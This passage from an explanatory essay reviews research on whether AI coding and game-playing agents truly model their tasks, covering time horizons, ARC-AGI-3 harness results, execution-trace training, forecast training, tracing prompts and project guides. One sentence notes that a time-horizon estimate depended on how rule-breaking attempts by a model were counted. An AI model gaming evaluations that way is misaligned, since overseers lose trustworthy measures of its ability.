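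Motivation explains less of what happened in the research study. The agents knew the standard they had to meet, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they misrepresented their results to reach it. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Poor judgement about the research itself seems a better explanation than low effort, even though agents stopped with money left over. The harness for GPT-5.6 Sol restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, and the agent still made no original contribution after spending its whole budget in just over two days.

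## Whether better models, training and tools remove the limits

Many of the failures in these experiments come from models that have since been replaced, and some became rarer when researchers changed the instructions or the harness. Results from newer models, training methods and tools can therefore help show whether a failure is lasting or temporary, provided it is clear what improved.

An agent's score can rise for three reasons. The agent may have a better internal model of the task. It may have a better external record, such as notes, project guides or saved reasoning that the harness puts back into its context. Or it may do more computation, by reasoning for longer or trying several answers. Suppose an agent that used to edit `quantity.py` now puts its check in `validate`. It may have worked out that both routes pass through that function, read this in a project guide, or drafted five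 patches and picked the best.

### Longer tasks

A common measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A longer horizon shows that agents can finish longer jobs, but not why. If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the others, its horizon is the number of steps n for which

pⁿ = 0.5

At 99% accuracy per step, the horizon is about 69 steps, and at 99.5% it is about 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, even if the agent's model of the task is no better than before. A better model of the program would lower the error rate, but so would making fewer editing mistakes or using error messages better.

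The strongest models are also hard to measure. A set of tasks can't establish time horizons much longer than its longest tasks, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted rule-breaking attempts.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of whether a model can work out how something unfamiliar behaves. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, discover the rules and the goal, and plan. People can solve all of them. Memorised code helps little, so a simple version of the pattern-matching explanation predicts that models will do poorly.

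*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
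|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large gain over Sol, and the software around the models doesn't explain it.

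The remaining gap, from 62.7% to 99.9%, most likely arises because the Provider Adapter preserves Astra's reasoning. In the Standard harness, Astra lost any reasoning it didn't write down and may have spent much of its effort working the same things out again. With its reasoning preserved, the level of effort hardly mattered. A better model can't explain the gap, because both harnesses ran the same one. Nor can more computation, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every level of effort and used 49% fewer tokens where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level.

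Astra's notes show that it was doing more than reacting to the latest screen. It invented a compact notation for each game's objects, rules and unfinished plans. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, which way the player faced and that the player carried nothing. In a third harness, where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze-like game, then added rules for combat and moving guards. It also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

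These notes and programs are good evidence that a current model can build a working model of an unfamiliar system, revise it and act on it. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure. The result is evidence against blind trial and error, though the action count doesn't measure how much thought went on between actions.

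The games have fixed rules and goals, which makes them much simpler in that respect than a software project. In SWE-Shift, Astra succeeded in only about a quarter of the runs where something relevant changed during a repair, although strict checks explain some of the failures. A game also shows when the player has reached the goal, whereas nothing in the order-import program indicates that the shop wanted to keep its returns.

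### Training on what code does

Ordinary training shows a model what code looks like. The Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, tried to teach a model what code does when it runs. The team trained its Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, on records of running programs:

1. Collect Python functions and generate inputs for them.
2. Run each function and record its local variables as each line runs.
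3. Turn the record into a sequence that alternates between lines of code and the values of the variables, leaving out values that haven't changed.
4. Train the model to continue such sequences, so that it learns to predict both the next line to run and its effect.

For `quantity.py`, a sequence might show a variable holding the text "-3", the line that converts it, and then a new variable holding the number −3. The team traced more than 120 million functions this way. It also collected 3 million runs in which other models tried to repair software, and trained the new model to predict both the agent's actions and the computer's responses. The team kept failed runs because they also show how a computer responds.

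The finished model solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when it wrote several patches for each and submitted the highest-ranked one. The score doesn't show how much the traces contributed, because the model also had extensive reinforcement learning, in which it practised tasks and was rewarded for correct results, and used extra computation to write several patches.

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, tested the skill that the traces were meant to teach. The model had to write out a program's execution line by line and reach the correct output. It did this for 85.0% of the short programs in one benchmark and 91.4% in another. Text values caused many of the errors. On the first benchmark, they made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers.

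Small independent errors don't account for this. Rahmani chose 15 text functions that the model handled correctly 95.3% of the time on average, then applied several in a row. If the errors had been independent, the model would have got five in a row right about 79% of the time, but it managed only 25%. It made no errors on similar chains with numbers, lists and other types, though Rahmani tested only ten chains of each type. Rahmani's explanation is that the same characters can become different tokens depending on the text around them. For example, the separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when `a-.-.b` is tokenized. If this is right, the weakness comes from how text is split into tokens, not from a failure to work out what the program does.

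Rahmani also gave the model programs that shuffled the values of five variables up to 128 times. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, usually because the model wrote the wrong next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps. It had evidently learned what each command does but tended to lose track of which one came next.

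Writing down every variable after every step also gives the model an external record, so each prediction depends mainly on the previous line of the trace. A coding agent can get the same values by running the program, so the training is useful to it mainly if it also improves the agent's decisions about what to edit.

### Predicting the result of an action

Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, trained agents to predict the results of their own actions, which is closer to the decisions they make during a repair. The method works as follows:

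1. Before each action, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast and a decision. The forecast states whether the next check will pass and whether the command will finish without crashing. The decision is either to trust the forecast or to abstain.
2. The model first learns this format from 12,500 successful runs on repository tasks. In these examples, the forecasts match the results that followed.
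3. The model then attempts new tasks several times each. Software compares each forecast with the real result, and training pushes the model towards the correct forecast.
4. Trusting a correct forecast earns a reward, trusting a wrong one brings a penalty, and abstaining has a fixed cost.
5. The method compares steps from different attempts at the same task in which the agent made the same forecast. It gives more credit to steps followed by better decisions about trust, in addition to the reward for solving the task.

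The penalty γ depends on the reward α and a target accuracy q:

γ = αq / (1 − q)

With a target of 0.8, for example, the penalty is four times the reward, so trusting forecasts produces a net gain only if more than 80% of them are right.

Ge and colleagues compared ANTE with agents trained on matching tasks and tool calls. One control agent made no forecasts, and another summarized its past steps instead. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved, for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

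| Training | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 24.4% | 41.8% | 51.0% |
| Summaries of past steps | 25.2% | 43.4% | 52.4% |
| Forecasts, without steps 4 and 5 | 25.4% | 43.6% | 54.2% |
| Full ANTE | 27.2% | 46.2% | 57.2% |

The largest model's score rose from 25.0% to 57.2% after this training, but most of that rise came from training that the first control also received. ANTE itself added 6.2 points. The control that wrote past summaries still finished 4.8 points behind ANTE, which suggests that the extra writing isn't the whole reason for the gain. Ge and colleagues measured run-to-run variation by testing one trained copy of each model three times, which doesn't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training. But ANTE beat both controls at all three model sizes and on three sets of terminal tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

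During training, the largest model's accuracy at predicting whether a check would pass rose from 44% to 69%. The model may have become better at predicting, but the increase could also come from better edits. As an agent's edits improve, more checks pass, so even an agent that always predicted a pass would be right more often.

The gains on other benchmarks are also ambiguous. Across eleven of them, ANTE averaged 6.2 points more than the agent trained without forecasts. If it had mainly learned how programs behave, its largest gains should have been on predicting what code does. It gained 1.8, 6.6 and 2.8 points on those benchmarks, compared with 16.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Some of the code scores were already high, which left less room for improvement, but the training may still have improved general reasoning as much as any model of programs.

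A forecast of test results is also only a small part of a task model. An agent that edits `quantity.py` can correctly predict that the visible test will pass, but making that prediction wouldn't lead it to the partner feed. The one-sentence summary could mention the feed, but training doesn't directly reward accurate summaries because the software can't check them.

Ge and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between actions. Whenever the agent abstained or predicted failure, it drafted three alternatives and carried out the one with the best forecast. This added 1.4 points for the smallest model and 0.6 for the largest. The smallest model used about 31% more tokens. The gains come from extra computation, but that computation can only help if the forecasts contain some useful information.

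### Making an agent trace the code

Training may not be necessary if agents already have a useful ability and seldom use it. To test this, Liu and colleagues built DeskCheck, named after the practice of tracing a program by hand. It changes the harness's instructions so that an agent has to reason about what the code does at four points:

- To find the fault, it follows likely paths through the program with concrete inputs.
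- After writing a patch, it works out by hand what the patch would do with several inputs.
- It lists the requirements in the problem report and traces the patch against each one.
- Before writing tests, it decides which inputs to try and what the correct outputs are.

On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, this raised MiniMax-M3's score from 54.72% to 65.25%, GPT-5.6 Luna's from 53.08% to 59.37% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 42.82% to 51.16%. DeskCheck also solved two tasks on which ordinary agents had failed. In the qutebrowser task, it found the eighth function by following the calls instead of the wording of the report. In the other, the ordinary agent had been unable to set up a real test, but DeskCheck traced its own first patch, noticed that the condition was wrong and corrected it.

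More computation explains little of the gain. Token use rose by 6% for MiniMax-M3 and 15% for Haiku, and fell by 14% for Luna. On 100 tasks, Liu and colleagues also tested a version that kept the separate stages but removed the explicit tracing. With MiniMax-M3, it solved 53%, the same as the ordinary agent. Adding the tracing back one stage at a time raised this to 56%, 58%, 61% and 68%. With 100 tasks, the smaller steps could easily be due to chance, but the total rise of 15 points is less likely to be.

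The largest single gain came from planning inputs and outputs before writing tests. The agent then ran those tests, so this gain reflects both reasoning about the code and evidence from running it. The tracing also produced false alarms. Across the three models, agents checking patches against the requirements found apparent faults in 804, then decided that 262 of these needed no change. Nearly half of the 262 went on to pass the benchmark.

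DeskCheck didn't change the models' weights, so the gain can't come from new knowledge in the network. It suggests that some earlier failures occurred because the models didn't do reasoning they were capable of. However, people specified in the instructions when to trace the code, and an agent with a good task model would ideally recognise when to do so for itself.

Some of the remaining failures may be correct patches that the tests rejected. Human reviewers examined 234 tasks that MiniMax-M3 failed both with and without DeskCheck, and judged about 40% of the patches to be correct in each case. In one task, the hidden tests called five helper functions by names that did not appear in the problem report.

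### What written guidance adds

A project guide for agents, usually a file called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, is an external record that agents can use without new training. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested such guides on 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written one. Four agents attempted each task with no guide, with the developers' guide, and with a model-generated one.

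| Model | No guide | Generated guide | Developers' guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

The guides written by developers raised the average score by 2.4 points, and the generated ones lowered it by about 2. Either change could be due to chance, but the difference of about 4 points between the two kinds of guide is less likely to be. In February, The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help* reported a gain of about 4 points from developers' guides, which is higher than the paper's current figure. Generated guides also lowered scores by half a point on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no guides written by developers, but that change could be due to chance too.

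The agents responded to the guides. They used the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when a guide mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Generated guides raised costs by 20% to 23%. But the guides didn't help the agents reach the relevant files sooner, even though many contained an overview of the project.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated guides mostly repeated existing documentation. In a test that left out Claude Code, they deleted the projects' other documentation, and the generated guides then raised scores by 2.7 points on average. This fits the missing-facts explanation, in which a fact helps only if the agent doesn't already have it. The Decoder mentions a similar result from Vercel, a company that makes web development tools, where persistent guidance clearly helped agents because it described features too new to be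 in the models' training data.

Guidance can also change how an agent works without changing the result. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, one project's guide included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran all the tests an average of 3.67 times per run without the guide and 2.44 times with it. In 36 other runs on two tasks that agents had nearly solved, the guides never turned a failure into a success.

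Facts about the particular task seem to matter much more. When Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the problem reports in SWE-bench Lite as precise specifications, GPT-5.2's score without a guide rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that rewrote the reports had seen the reference repair. It was told not to reveal the solution, but it could still tell which details the agent would need. For the order-import program, such a specification would probably say that the rule also applies to partner orders, which the agent would otherwise have to work out itself.

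The 138 tasks had descriptions written in the same way, so the agents already had many of the facts they needed. A guide might help more with the vague requests that programmers often make.

### Whose understanding is in the record?

An agent's success with an external record can be evidence that it has an internal model of its task. To write a useful note, the agent has to recognise which facts will matter later, and to use the note, it has to connect that note to the code it is working on. Astra's notes on the games are a good example because nobody had told it the rules. GPT-5.3-Codex similarly drew more accurate maps of a codebase when it could build on its earlier ones.

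The same success can also be evidence against an internal model. An agent can follow a guide's instruction to put every new check in `validate` without knowing that two routes meet there. It can also use a script to change hundreds of functions while keeping track of very few of them. In both cases, part of the understanding is in the guide or script, and the agent may fail when it needs something they leave out.

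Who wrote the record therefore matters a good deal. DeskCheck's instructions and the developers' guides contain human judgements about what to check and what to know. Notes that an agent writes for itself contain its own judgements, even if they are stored in a file. Whether the knowledge is in the network or the file may not matter to someone who only wants a correct patch, but it matters more for predicting what the agent will do in a project with no guide.

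Researchers could test the writing of notes separately from their use by swapping notes between models. A strong and a weak model would each explore the order-import program and write notes. Fresh copies of each model would then add the check, some with the strong model's notes and some with the weak model's. If the weak model did as well as the strong one when both had the strong model's notes, the hard part would be working out what to write. If the weak model still put the check in `quantity.py`, using the notes would also require understanding beyond what the notes contain.

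They could also plant a false statement in the notes, such as that partner orders bypass `runner.py`. An agent that relies entirely on the notes would look for a second place to put the check. One that uses the notes as part of its own working model should notice when it opens `feed.py` that the code contradicts the notes, and correct them.
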